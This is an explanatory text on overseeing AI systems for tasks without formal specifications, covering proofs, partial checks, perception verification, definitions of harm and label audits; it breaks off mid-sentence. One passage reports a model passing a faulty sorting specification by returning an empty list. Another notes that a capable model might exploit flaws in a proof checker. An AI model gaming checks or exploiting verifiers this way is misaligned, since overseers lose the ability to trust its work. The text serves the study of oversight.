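# Overseeing AI on tasks that cannot be formally specified

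## What it means for a task to have no specification

Overseeing an AI system means checking whether its outputs are right and acting on the result by correcting the system, retraining it or declining to use it. For some tasks, people can define a correct output so exactly that a computer can check for it. Nobody has managed to write such a definition for many other tasks, such as recognising people in photographs, writing fiction and drafting legal arguments, although people do this work every day and often agree about the results. AI systems now do a great deal of this work too, so overseers need other ways to check them.

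### A task with a specification

Sorting is the textbook case of a task that people can specify. Suppose a program receives a list X of numbers and returns a list Y. Y is correct if it meets two conditions:

1. Y is a permutation of X: it contains the same numbers, each the same number of times.
2. No number in Y is larger than the number after it.

Neither condition is enough alone. A program that returned its input unchanged would meet condition 1, and one that always returned 1, 2, 3 would meet condition 2. In *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq*, Drămnesc, Jebelean and Stratulat (2026) express the permutation condition with multisets, which are collections that record how many times each element appears but not the order. If M(X) is the multiset of the elements of X, the condition is M(Y) = M(X). They proved three versions of one sorting algorithm correct, ranging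 from simple and slow to efficient, with the same definition of a correctly sorted list for all three.

The two conditions together form a specification, which is a statement of what counts as a correct output, precise enough that a procedure can check any output against it. For programs, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, add that a specification should relate only input and output, whatever method the program uses, and should exclude every wrong output. Verification means showing that outputs meet the specification. A computer can verify a single list by counting and comparing. To verify the whole program, someone has to supply a proof that covers every possible input, which a computer can then check.

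Specifications can be wrong. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on writing programs with proofs that they meet formal specifications. One specification was meant for a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required the output to be in order, and it required every x to be in the output exactly when x was in the input and occurred once in the output. A model wrote a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list counts as in order, and because it contains no x, both halves of the "exactly when" are false for every x, so the condition holds. The proof checker accepted the program because it only compares a program with its specification and has no access to what the specification's writers wanted.

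Closing such gaps takes work. Yang and colleagues spent several person-weeks of expert time writing and reviewing specifications for 164 short programming exercises. The best of six models, all from 2025 or earlier, produced specifications that passed the team's checks for 46 of the exercises. This figure understates the models' skill at writing specifications, because the checks also require proofs. Even with the experts' specifications, the model that was best at proving completed the proofs for only 50 exercises.

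### The oracle problem

Software testers faced the same general difficulty, which they call the oracle problem, long before language models. A test oracle, a term that first appeared in work by William Howden in 1978, is a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. Without an oracle, a tester can feed a program any number of inputs and record the outputs, but cannot tell whether they are right.

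*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, compares a real oracle D with a ground truth G, an imagined oracle that always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). For example, an oracle that accepts any run in which the program does not crash is complete if correct runs never crash. It is far from sound, because programs often give wrong answers without crashing. G is used to state the definitions, but Barr and colleagues note that nobody knows it outside trivial cases.

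A good specification yields an automatic oracle. Without one, testers look for partial substitutes, and when those run out, a person has to look at the output and decide whether it is correct. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 concerned oracles derived from specifications, and 56 concerned ways of coping without any automatic oracle. The count is old, but it suggests how much of the field's effort went into cases where someone had already written down the standard.

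### Why "pedestrian" resists definition

A pedestrian detector receives a camera image and decides whether it contains a pedestrian. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive software, assumes that engineers start from a complete specification of each safety requirement. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines which of the standard's methods still apply when engineers cannot write such a specification. About half of the recommended verification and testing methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them, no longer apply, even on the generous assumption that engineers can interpret the detector's inner workings.

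A specification of "pedestrian" would need a list of conditions that are together necessary and sufficient, and nobody has one. Salay and Czarnecki offer a sufficient condition, meaning that whatever meets it is a pedestrian: an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and standing up. They say it works with high likelihood, though a mannequin in a shop window also meets it. The condition is not necessary, because someone sitting in a wheelchair, missing an arm, with their head hidden behind another object, is a pedestrian but fails it. For a necessary condition they suggest being less than eight feet tall, which excludes most lampposts but not dogs or dustbins.

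A deeper problem with the list is that it replaces one undefined word, "pedestrian", with four. In logical notation, the sufficient condition is roughly that the image contains parts l, l′, t, a, a′ and h such that Leg(l), Leg(l′), Torso(t), Arm(a), Arm(a′) and Head(h) all hold, and the parts are distinct and connected. A computer cannot apply this condition to an array of pixels without a definition of "leg", and legs are no easier to define than pedestrians, since they may be in trousers, under a long coat, prosthetic, or half hidden by a parked car. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, and relate it to a question in cognitive science about how symbols connect to the things they stand for. The sorting conditions also depend on further terms, but those soon reduce to counting and comparing numbers, which a computer can do.

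Descriptions closer to the image help somewhat. Salay and Czarnecki point to models that represent a body as flexibly joined parts, though such models still learn some of their content from examples. The difficulty comes from the human category. By their account, engineers could precisely specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres", because they can use radar, laser ranging and signal processing to determine whether something is in the way.

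So instead of writing a definition, developers collect images, have people label them, and train a model on the labels. A specification would cover every possible input, including those nobody has thought of, but a finite set of examples may not represent the inputs it leaves out. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters, which the makers of many detection datasets did not foresee. A detector trained on such data would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. Whether that is an error depends on what the car does next, because a rider is as easily hurt as a pedestrian but moves much faster.

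Agreement with the labels is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the quality that matters, which here is noticing the people on the road. The faulty sorting specification was also a proxy, for "sort this and remove the duplicates", and the empty list met it.

### Three kinds of task

Pedestrian detection is a perceptual task. The question "is there a pedestrian in this image?" usually has a factual answer, which anyone standing in the street at the time could have given. People can also answer it well from the image, but they cannot write out the rule they use.

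Whether a story is good is an aesthetic question, so it can't be settled by going and looking, as the question of whether a pedestrian is in the street can. Readers can name virtues, such as a plot that holds together or dialogue that sounds like speech, but they weigh them differently, and a story can lack any of them and be better for it. Barr and colleagues allow, as a philosophical position, that a human oracle might be correct by definition, which would make correctness a subjective assessment. That position would be odd for pedestrians but is reasonable for stories, because two readers can disagree about a story without either being mistaken.

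A legal brief, the written argument a lawyer submits to a court, calls for a different kind of judgement. A clerk or a program can check much of it, including whether the cited cases exist, the quotations match and the document keeps to the page limit. Whether the brief is sound depends on whether the precedents really support the claim, whether the argument survives the opponent's best reply, and whether it omits a damaging authority. Lawyers disagree about these questions, but they give reasons, and one of them may be wrong. Most diagnosis, policy advice and scientific review call for the same kind of judgement. Real work mixes the kinds, since the quality of a brief also depends on how well it is written.

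### Criteria, judgement and outcomes

A task may be called "hard to check" because nobody can write the criteria, because people judge the output badly, or because nobody can safely wait and see what happens. These are separate properties, and a method that addresses one may be useless for another.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are also hard to supervise, which means that human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. Adding raters helps when their errors are random, but it doesn't correct an error they all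 share.

Bowkis and colleagues give spotting a bus in a picture as an example of a fuzzy task that is easy to supervise. People get the answer right even though nobody can say precisely what makes it right. Salay and Czarnecki make the same point about pedestrians, observing that all humans are subject-matter experts on them. The bus example fits the Institute's own definition slightly awkwardly, because hardly anyone disagrees about buses and the task is fuzzy only in lacking criteria. Bowkis and colleagues also count writing as easy to supervise, because people can give a reliable training signal. That seems right for clear prose but less obviously so for stories, where the signal depends on whom one asks.

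Other tasks are the reverse, with clear criteria but outputs that people judge poorly by eye. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reports on a project that added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about the distribution of prime numbers, to the library of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A computer can check a proof against that statement even if the proof is far too long for anyone to read. Another example is TimSort, the default sorting routine in Java, Android and Python, which runs on billions of devices. De Gouw and de Boer describe an attempt to prove that it met a specification. The attempt failed because the program had a bug, which years of widespread use had not revealed. *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015) works out the conditions under which the Java version crashes and derives a version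 without the bug.

When criteria are missing and judgement is poor, agreement among experts gives little assurance that they are right. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The example shows that experts can be wrong together, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

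Physics recovered because physicists could safely test the idea, even if it was wrong. The third property is therefore whether people can observe outcomes safely, since trial and error can then correct bad judgement over time. Bowkis and colleagues think this works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. They think it fails for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because wrongly judging a powerful model safe could lead to its release before anyone finds the mistake. This is one reason they warn about automating alignment research. Alignment researchers instead rely on proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models.

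The table places the running examples, with sorting at one end and the safety of a powerful model at the other.

| Task | Can people write sufficient criteria? | Do people judge the output reliably? | Can people safely observe the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list | Yes | Poorly by eye if the list is long | Yes, in testing |
| Finding a pedestrian in an image | No | Yes, if the image is clear | Yes with recorded footage, no in a moving car |
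| Writing a good story | No | They know what they like, and differ | Yes |
| Drafting a sound legal brief | Only for parts of it | Lawyers fairly well, laypeople badly | Partly: the ruling comes late and depends on more than the brief |
| Deciding whether a powerful model is safe | No | No, according to Bowkis and colleagues | No |

The entry for the brief shows that reliability depends on both the task and the judge. Bowkis and colleagues propose studying tasks that are easy for an expert to supervise but hard for anyone else, because the expert's verdict can then serve as the correct answer when testing methods that help laypeople.

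An overseer who has no specification can draw on four sources of evidence:

- Reference datasets, sets of cases with answers that overseers have agreed to treat as the standard: how often does the system give the answer that careful people settled on?
- Disagreement among raters, the people who label or score outputs: is there one answer for the system to match, or several that competent people would defend?
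- Consistency checks, which compare a system's answers to related questions: can these answers all be right at once, whatever the truth is?
- Behavioural probes, cases that someone constructs so that rival explanations of the system's behaviour predict different outputs: is the system responding to the pedestrian, or to the zebra crossing that usually comes with one?

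## Finding the part of a task that can be specified

Most tasks without a specification still have parts that a machine can check. For example, nobody can define a good summary of a medical visit, but a good one never gives the wrong dose. This condition is a partial specification. Every correct output meets it, but an output can meet it and still be wrong. In the terms Barr and colleagues use for test oracles, it is complete but not sound. An overseer should look for such conditions first because they leave fewer questions for people to judge.

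### Working through a medical summary

The search has three steps:

1. List what a good output must do.
2. Mark each item as checkable by code, checkable against a record, or left to judgement.
3. Estimate what share of serious failures the checkable items would catch.

Suppose a language model writes the summary from a transcript of the visit, and the clinic also holds the patient's chart and the prescriptions the doctor issued. The first two steps might produce this list:

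| A good summary | How to check it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Has an entry under every required heading | Code | The entry is wrong |
| Gives the drug and dose of each new prescription | Record: the prescription | The doctor prescribed the wrong dose |
| Lists every allergy on the chart | Record: the chart | The patient first mentioned an allergy at this visit |
| Quotes the patient accurately | Record: the transcript | The quotation misleads out of context |
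| Includes everything the next doctor will need | Judgement | Reviewers miss an omission because nothing on the page points to it |
| Puts the main problem first | Judgement | Doctors disagree about which problem is the main one |

The overseer should then test each checkable item by looking for a good summary that fails it. For example, "Every drug in the summary appears among the new prescriptions" would wrongly fail a good summary that mentions a drug the patient has stopped taking. The narrower wording in the table avoids this. Replacing a judgement item with a checkable proxy can miss what the item was meant to assess. A readability formula can measure whether the sentences are short, but a patient can read short sentences and still not know which tablets to take.

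In the third step, doctors review past summaries and pick out the serious failures, ideally before they learn which checks exist. Suppose they find 40. In 12 the drug or dose is wrong, in 6 a charted allergy is missing, in 14 the summary omits something the patient said, and in 8 it emphasises the wrong things. The dose check catches 11 of the 12 drug or dose errors and misses one because the prescription itself was wrong. The allergy check catches all 6 missing allergies. The two checks together catch 17 of the 40 failures, or about 43 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 29 to 58 per cent.

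The true share is probably lower still. The sample contains only failures that somebody noticed, and people notice a wrong dose more easily than a missing remark. The estimate also applies only to the current model, because a model trained to pass the checks will make a different mix of mistakes.

### What makes a specification useful

Some items on such a list will repay the effort of formalising them and others will not. Mike Dodds gives a rule of thumb for telling them apart in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from a company that does formal verification for clients. The most useful formal specifications, in his experience, often have five marks:

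- **Mathematically clean:** people can write them with fairly simple mathematical notions.
- **Easy to reason about:** people can study the specification in order to understand the system.
- **Encapsulated:** the system has a clear boundary, and the specification describes what happens there.
- **Broadly agreed upon:** designers and users accept that the system should match it.
- **Stable under change:** it changes little when the system evolves.

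The dose check has all five properties. It compares two entries, needs no access to the model's workings, and would still work if the model were replaced. No doctor would dispute it. The requirement "includes everything the next doctor will need" lacks at least two of the properties, agreement and stability, because what the next doctor needs depends on who that doctor is and what happens to the patient in the meantime.

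Dodds identifies compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) as systems that can be specified well, and formal verification has succeeded on these same kinds of systems. He hypothesizes that verifying a system with a good specification is "not difficult, merely expensive". Verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would cost an absurd amount, but researchers know how to do it because they have already verified another compiler. Nobody could start verifying a web browser, because nobody can formally state what a web browser is. Dodds thinks most systems are like the browser. He allows that more systems can become specifiable, since today's specifiable systems became so only through half a century of work on the tools.

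His main example is PDF, which is a hard case even though it has a well-maintained standard, a huge stock of example files and many programs that read them. People who cannot open a file tend to blame the program, so the makers of PDF readers have a reason to repair faulty files. Each reader does this slightly differently, so two readers may interpret the same faulty file in different ways. In a large collection, some files clearly follow the standard and some are clearly malicious, but for most, nobody can say whether they are good or bad.

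Galois spent several years formalising PDF for DARPA, the US defence research agency. It worked with the association that maintains the standard and built a new language for the project. The resulting specification did not describe how real PDF readers behave. It also did not settle how they should behave, and Dodds does not see a clear route to one that would. The team had the skill and the notation, but there was no agreement on what the correct behaviour was.

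An overseer can easily test for the same problem by running a draft check on outputs that experts already accept. If the check rejects many of them, either the check or the practice is wrong, and someone has to decide which. Dodds reports that when he shows clients a mismatch between their system and its specification, they often reply that it doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago.

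### Partial specifications for perception

The medical checks work because the clinic keeps records to compare the summary with. A camera image has no such record, so engineers have tried several ways to work without a definition.

The simplest way to specify part of a task is to use necessary conditions. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, recommend that the car-safety standard require partial specifications of perception where possible, instead of complete ones. Their example is a nine-foot height limit for pedestrians. Developers can build the rule into training or check the trained model against it.

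A rule of this kind can only overturn a detection. It exposes a detector that reports a twelve-foot pedestrian, but if the detector misses a child in the road, there is no detection to measure. Catching misses requires a sufficient condition, which soon raises the grounding problem of defining "leg" and "torso". Some checks that run while the car drives do a little better. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes one that flags objects flickering in and out of successive video frames. This can reveal a momentary miss, but not a pedestrian who was never detected. Another check turns rules of the highway code into logical assertions.

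#### Using a simulator as the specification

A driving simulator does have a record of what is in each picture, because it draws the picture from a list of settings. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, use those settings as the specification. Let s be one configuration of settings, including where the pedestrians stand, and let g(s) be the image the simulator draws from it. A perception network p receives the image and tries to recover the settings. It is correct if, for every configuration s that the simulator accepts,

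‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε,

where the left side measures the error in the recovered settings and ε is the largest error that the rest of the car can tolerate. Developers can limit the requirement to settings that matter, such as the number and positions of pedestrians. A separate component decides how to drive, and developers verify it against the traffic rules, so a change in the rules does not require a new proof about perception.

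Such a proof covers every scene the simulator could draw, including combinations nobody thought to test. Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite a fatal crash after which the manufacturer admitted that the camera had failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. If the simulator's settings allow white trucks and bright skies, the proof has to cover the two together.

The paper's demonstration is far simpler. The images are small black-and-white grids in which each white pixel is an obstacle, and the network must signal a change of direction exactly when there is a white pixel in the bottom half. That task already has a complete specification, so the demonstration tries out the tools but does not test the idea. The abstract reports a successful proof, but the paper defers the experimental results to a later version and leaves the encoding of a realistic simulator to future work.

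Even a perfect proof of this kind does not show that the simulator resembles the street. If the simulator contains no electric scooters, for example, the proof does not cover them. Girard-Satabin and colleagues require the simulator's images to be realistic and varied enough, but nobody can state that requirement formally, for the same reason that nobody can formally define a pedestrian.

Later research goes beyond white pixels. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, build a mapping from a system's physical state to its camera image that verification tools can bound. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a learned model and tests the method on a braking system in the CARLA driving simulator and on three simpler control tasks.

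*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses the remaining gap by adding a statistical test of whether the simplified model used in the proof still fits when the system moves to a new environment. In both of its case studies, the model's predictions covered all the observed trajectories. This is probably the right way to treat the gap, but the last step of the argument is then an estimate from samples. The paper also notes that nobody has yet shown whether neural networks that render photorealistic scenes are sound enough for such proofs.

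#### Using a second network as the specification

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, do without the simulator. Suppose a network f drives a car and must slow down for stop signs. They train a second network g only to recognise stop signs, and then state the requirement as a formula about both:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate", for every image x.

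A verifier can try to prove this or find an image that violates it. They advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different design, so that the two do not share systematic errors.

Xie and colleagues tested the approach on traffic signs and handwritten digits, using very small networks. One property was that whenever the specification network recognises a given sign or digit, the main network gives the same answer. The networks for this property had three hidden layers of at most twelve neurons each. The verifier proved the property for every traffic sign network, using images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, and Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains the success. For digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time. These failures are unsurprising because the networks had not been trained to satisfy the property.

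The method does not show that g is right. If neither network recognises a stop sign half covered in snow, the formula holds for that image even though the car does not stop. If g never answered "yes", every driving network would pass, just as the empty list met the faulty sorting specification. A counterexample does not show which network made the mistake, but it is still useful because it gives a person a specific image to look at.

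*Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (2025) uses a related approach, with instructions such as "go to an area like this image". An embedding is the list of numbers into which a trained network converts an image, and the specification treats two places as alike if their embeddings are close. Engineers are therefore not limited to an object detector's fixed set of object categories. The approach again relies on an assumption, here that places with close embeddings are alike in the ways that matter for the task.

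### If proofs become cheap

Until recently, the effort of writing proofs limited formal verification, but AI is removing that limit. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how this could allow scalable formal oversight, which means checking the work of AI systems, chiefly code, by requiring proofs that it meets formal specifications. AI systems can now prove difficult theorems in Lean, and the post's author expects them to make proofs in general easy to produce. A proof holds whatever the motives of the model that produced it, so the method could work even on a model that nobody trusts. An AI judge doesn't offer the same assurance, because it may share the faults of the model it is judging.

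The author acknowledges several weaknesses. A program can satisfy every condition its overseers wrote down and still be dangerous in a way they did not think of, and a capable model might find a flaw in the proof checker. The main difficulty is writing the specifications, which the author calls exceedingly difficult even for experts. The author writes that nobody has "even remotely solved" this problem and doubts that the programme is workable until somebody does. Better tools for writing specifications are therefore high on the post's list of research problems.

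Dodds, who coined the term "scalable formal oversight" with Evan Miyazono, expects that if proofs become easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck on specifications. When he writes a specification with clients and asks whether it should allow some behaviour, they often answer that they have never thought about it. They have to decide that first, and better tools may then help them express the decision.

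A reader of the LessWrong post argued, and its author agreed, that formalising a question such as "is this program safe?" splits it into two questions. The first is whether the program follows from the specification, which a machine can check. The second is whether the specification fits the world, which no proof from the specification can establish. Better tools move the difficulty into the second question.

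Zac Hatfield-Dodds made the same objection to a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which envisages a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves an AI system safe with respect to both. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that this moves the problem to showing that the world model is accurate enough. His example is a proposal to require proof that what DNA synthesis machines make is safe for humans. Biologists do not know what all of the DNA in a human body does, so he thinks the proof would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

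Hatfield-Dodds does not reject formal methods. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that about a million developers use. Instead of writing a full specification, a developer states a property that should always hold, and the library searches at random for inputs that break it. Dodds also comes to favour partial specifications. His example is the ordinary test case, which covers only one input but is useful immediately and takes little effort.

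The two sides agree that proofs are getting easier to produce and that specifications are scarce, but they differ over how much of the danger from AI comes from things that people can specify. Easier proofs could matter a great deal for the software that confines an AI system, since that software resembles the microkernels on Dodds's list. They would do little for the medical summary. A computer can check the summary's doses against the prescriptions in a fraction of a second without a proof, and the other failures have no specification, so a proof cannot rule them out.

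### The claimed proof that nobody can specify harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, goes further than either group of sceptics, arguing that a complete specification of harm is mathematically impossible for any system in which harm is defined outside the specification. If the proof worked, it would permanently limit what an overseer could formalise.

The argument uses information theory. Let O be the truth about whether something is harmful. Its entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer is in advance: zero if the answer is always the same, and one bit if half of all cases are harmful. Let V be the specification. The mutual information I(O; V) is the amount of that uncertainty which V removes:

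I(O; V) = H(O) − H(O | V),

where H(O | V) is the uncertainty that remains once V is known. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, states two premises, that harm is external to the specification and that H(O) > 0. The conclusion is that I(O; V) < H(O), so some uncertainty about harm always remains.

This conclusion does not follow from the premises. Young derives it from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. The theorem gives only "less than or equal to", so it does not establish that any information is lost. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in another room and a reliable camera reports how it landed. The coin is external to the report and has one bit of entropy, but the report carries the whole bit. A strict inequality needs a third premise, that the available evidence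 leaves some cases unsettled, and for harm that premise is most of what the argument set out to prove.

V has to be the verdict that the specification gives on the facts of a particular case. If V were the fixed text of the specification, it would not vary from case to case, so it would share no information with O, even for a task like sorting, whose specification is complete. If the facts of a case determine whether it is harmful, then some rule gives the right verdict every time, and I(O; V) equals H(O).

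With the premises relaxed in this way, a gap remains when the facts are incomplete or when people who know all the facts still disagree about whether they amount to harm. The facts are incomplete, for example, when an omission from a medical summary does harm only if a later doctor relies on it. Both situations are common, but their frequency varies by field, and Young proposes measuring it through large studies of how annotators disagree. The theorem also does not address the practical problem that a correct rule may exist but nobody can write it down, as seems to be the case for pedestrians.

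Young suggests I(O; V)/H(O) as a measure of how well a specification captures harm. If half of all cases are harmful and the verdict is right 90 per cent of the time for both harmful and harmless cases, the ratio is about 0.53. But a specification that was always wrong would score 1, the maximum, because reversing its verdicts would give the right answers. The ratio is therefore useful only with a separate measure of accuracy.

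Several groups have written formal definitions of harm, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers one as a starting point. Roughly, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level, and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose a treatment leaves a patient at 6 on a ten-point scale of health, when standard care would have led to 9 and no treatment to 2. The treatment did harm if the default is standard care but not if it is no treatment, so even with a precise definition, someone has to choose the default.

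The other definitions also depend on choices and assumptions outside the formula. In one example in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), the chain of causes is fairly straightforward, but it is much less clear whether anyone harmed the man involved. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) points out that a definition does not settle how to weigh severity against probability, or how to add up harm to different people. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) proposes algorithms that consider what would have happened if they had acted differently, and warns that they can still do harm if their causal model is wrong. So people can specify harm relative to a causal model and a default, but they still have to judge whether both are right.

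Young's practical proposal, which does not depend on the theorem, is to build limits on speed, force and reach into a robot's hardware. These limits hold whatever the software does, just as a circuit breaker trips whatever caused the excess current. They are also partial specifications. An engineer can test a cap on force without defining harm, but a robot that stays within the cap can still hand a patient the wrong pills.

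## Building and auditing a reference dataset

When no rule or existing record gives the right answers, overseers can build a reference dataset by having people carefully label a sample of cases. The system's score is the share of those cases in which its answer matches the label. The usefulness of that score depends on which cases the overseers collected and how often the labels are right. Recent audits of well-known datasets have found many wrong or missing labels.

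### Choosing the cases

Most of the cases should be a random sample from the system's real use, so that the score estimates how often the system will be right in service. For a pedestrian detector, that means footage from the streets where the car will drive, at all hours and in all weather. But a practitioner quoted in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) complains that most datasets capture sunny conditions.

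A random sample contains few rare cases, but Abrecht and colleagues point out that rare events with severe consequences can affect safety as much as frequent, milder ones. Suppose 1 per cent of pedestrians use wheelchairs. A random sample of 500 pedestrians would include about five of them, too few to reliably estimate how often a detector misses wheelchair users. An overseer could instead label 400 pedestrians on foot and 100 in wheelchairs. If the detector misses 8 of the first group (2 per cent) and 20 of the second (20 per cent), it misses 5.6 per cent of the sample. To estimate the miss rate on the street, the overseer must weight each group by its real share, which gives 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 20, or about 2.2 per cent. The overseer should also report the 20 per cent miss rate for wheelchair users, since the average hides it.

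Collecting the cases that existing models get wrong is a way to find hard cases, but it also collects mislabelled ones, because a model appears to fail when the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. According to a recent relabelling, 11 per cent of the labels in its 50,000-image validation set are wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers got wrong, 61 per cent were mislabelled. Only 11 per cent of these 1,892 images were hard cases of the kind people look for, with a single, correctly labelled object that no model could name.

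Overseers can still add model failures to the set if someone relabels them first. ImageNet-A, a benchmark that began as a collection of model failures, has about the same share of wrong labels as ImageNet. This may be partly because people later picked out the clear images.

### Choosing labellers and keeping them independent

Almost anyone can label pedestrians, but many labeling tasks require specialist knowledge. ImageNet's makers relied on crowd workers with little training. One ImageNet photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a different snake that looks almost the same to a non-expert. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, confirmed the error by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

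Experts are expensive, so it makes sense to use them mainly for the cases that test the system. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, did this for a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They trained it on more than 1.6 million retinal photographs with grades from several sources. A panel of three retina specialists settled the grades only for the 3,737 images used to tune the system and the 1,958 used to test it.

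Several people should label each case without seeing one another's answers. If three labellers choosing between two options each make mistakes in 10 per cent of cases, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in only 2.8 per cent of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong in 10 per cent, no better than one labeller.

Showing labellers a suggested answer makes shared mistakes more likely. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabelled four standard datasets, asking at least 11 people to classify each object with a suggested class shown, and repeated some of the work without suggestions. For kitchen objects, the suggested class received 16.8 percentage points more of the votes when it was shown. There was little or no such effect for KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, presumably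 because road users are easier to tell apart than kitchenware.

Suggestions also help people notice what they overlooked. Volkov and colleagues describe a set of difficult images on which the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, differed from those of their annotators. On review, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half the cases. It therefore seems best to collect labels without suggestions first, then have annotators review them against a model's answers.

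### Resolving conflicts

When labellers disagree, taking a majority vote requires the least work. Krause and colleagues compared this with adjudication, in which the labellers discuss each disputed case until they agree. Three specialists first graded the 1,958 test photographs independently, on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe form. They then reviewed every photograph with any disagreement, partly in live sessions.

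If the agreed grades are taken as correct, the majority vote missed 11.9 per cent of the cases of moderate or worse disease, while individual specialists missed between 18 and 26 per cent. The vote did about as well as could be expected, because if three people each miss 22 per cent of cases independently, at least two of them will miss the same case about 12 per cent of the time. Discussion can do better, because a specialist who alone has noticed a tiny bulge in a blood vessel can point it out to the others instead of being outvoted two to one. The discussions also revealed that some specialists had been using a different rule for one type of swelling, which a vote would not have shown.

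The better reference made improvements to the model easier to see. When the team gave the model sharper images, its score for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 (1 is perfect) against the agreed grades. Against the majority vote, the same change appeared to bring a gain of less than 1 per cent.

The study can't show how often the agreed grades were wrong, because it treated them as correct. The specialists did not discuss photographs that all three had graded alike, so any mistake they shared stayed in the reference. An overseer can look for such mistakes by having a new grader check a random sample of the unanimous cases.

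Panel discussions take a lot of expert time, and a confident panelist may persuade the others of a wrong answer. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) describes a lighter procedure. Two specialists graded each image independently, then took turns revising their grades after seeing each other's grades and comments. If they still disagreed after each had graded the image three times, a senior specialist decided alone. This limits the time experts spend on each image, but for the hardest cases the reference is one person's opinion. With either procedure, the dataset should keep every individual label, because the final answer doesn't show which cases the labellers disagreed on.

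### What audits find

Guo cites a 2021 audit by Northcutt and colleagues, which covered ten test sets, including ImageNet, and showed that label errors can change which model ranks first. Volkov and colleagues have now relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set from scratch. Seven trained annotators marked every object from the 1,000 classes that a viewer would notice at once. About 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8 per cent of images that show nothing from any of the classes. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, so the choice of a single "correct" label was often arbitrary and usually came from the search term that had found the image.

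Volkov and colleagues had expected to write reliable guidelines first and then apply them, but new questions, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, kept forcing revisions. They conclude that nobody can label a dataset of this size properly in one pass, and their annotators are now going through the images again with the finished guidelines. Even thorough audits disagree. Guo compared the new labels with a relabelling from 2020 and found that the two agreed for only 86 per cent of images on whether the original label was right.

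In the driving datasets, most errors are missing objects. Penquitt and colleagues found 60 per cent more objects in KITTI than its labels record. That figure overstates KITTI's errors, because its makers deliberately left some regions unlabelled and many of the extra objects are tiny. If one counts only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was clear to at least 80 per cent of annotators, the missing ones come to 2.4 per cent of the original labels. Some omissions are still serious in a dataset used for driving. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that in 1,497 KITTI images the original labels missed 228 pedestrians entirely and gave another 156 an inaccurate outline.

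The new KITTI labels are not complete either. Expert reviewers estimated that they miss 11.6 per cent of visible objects, against 41.5 per cent for the originals. An overseer should therefore schedule audits in advance, and each one needs two samples:

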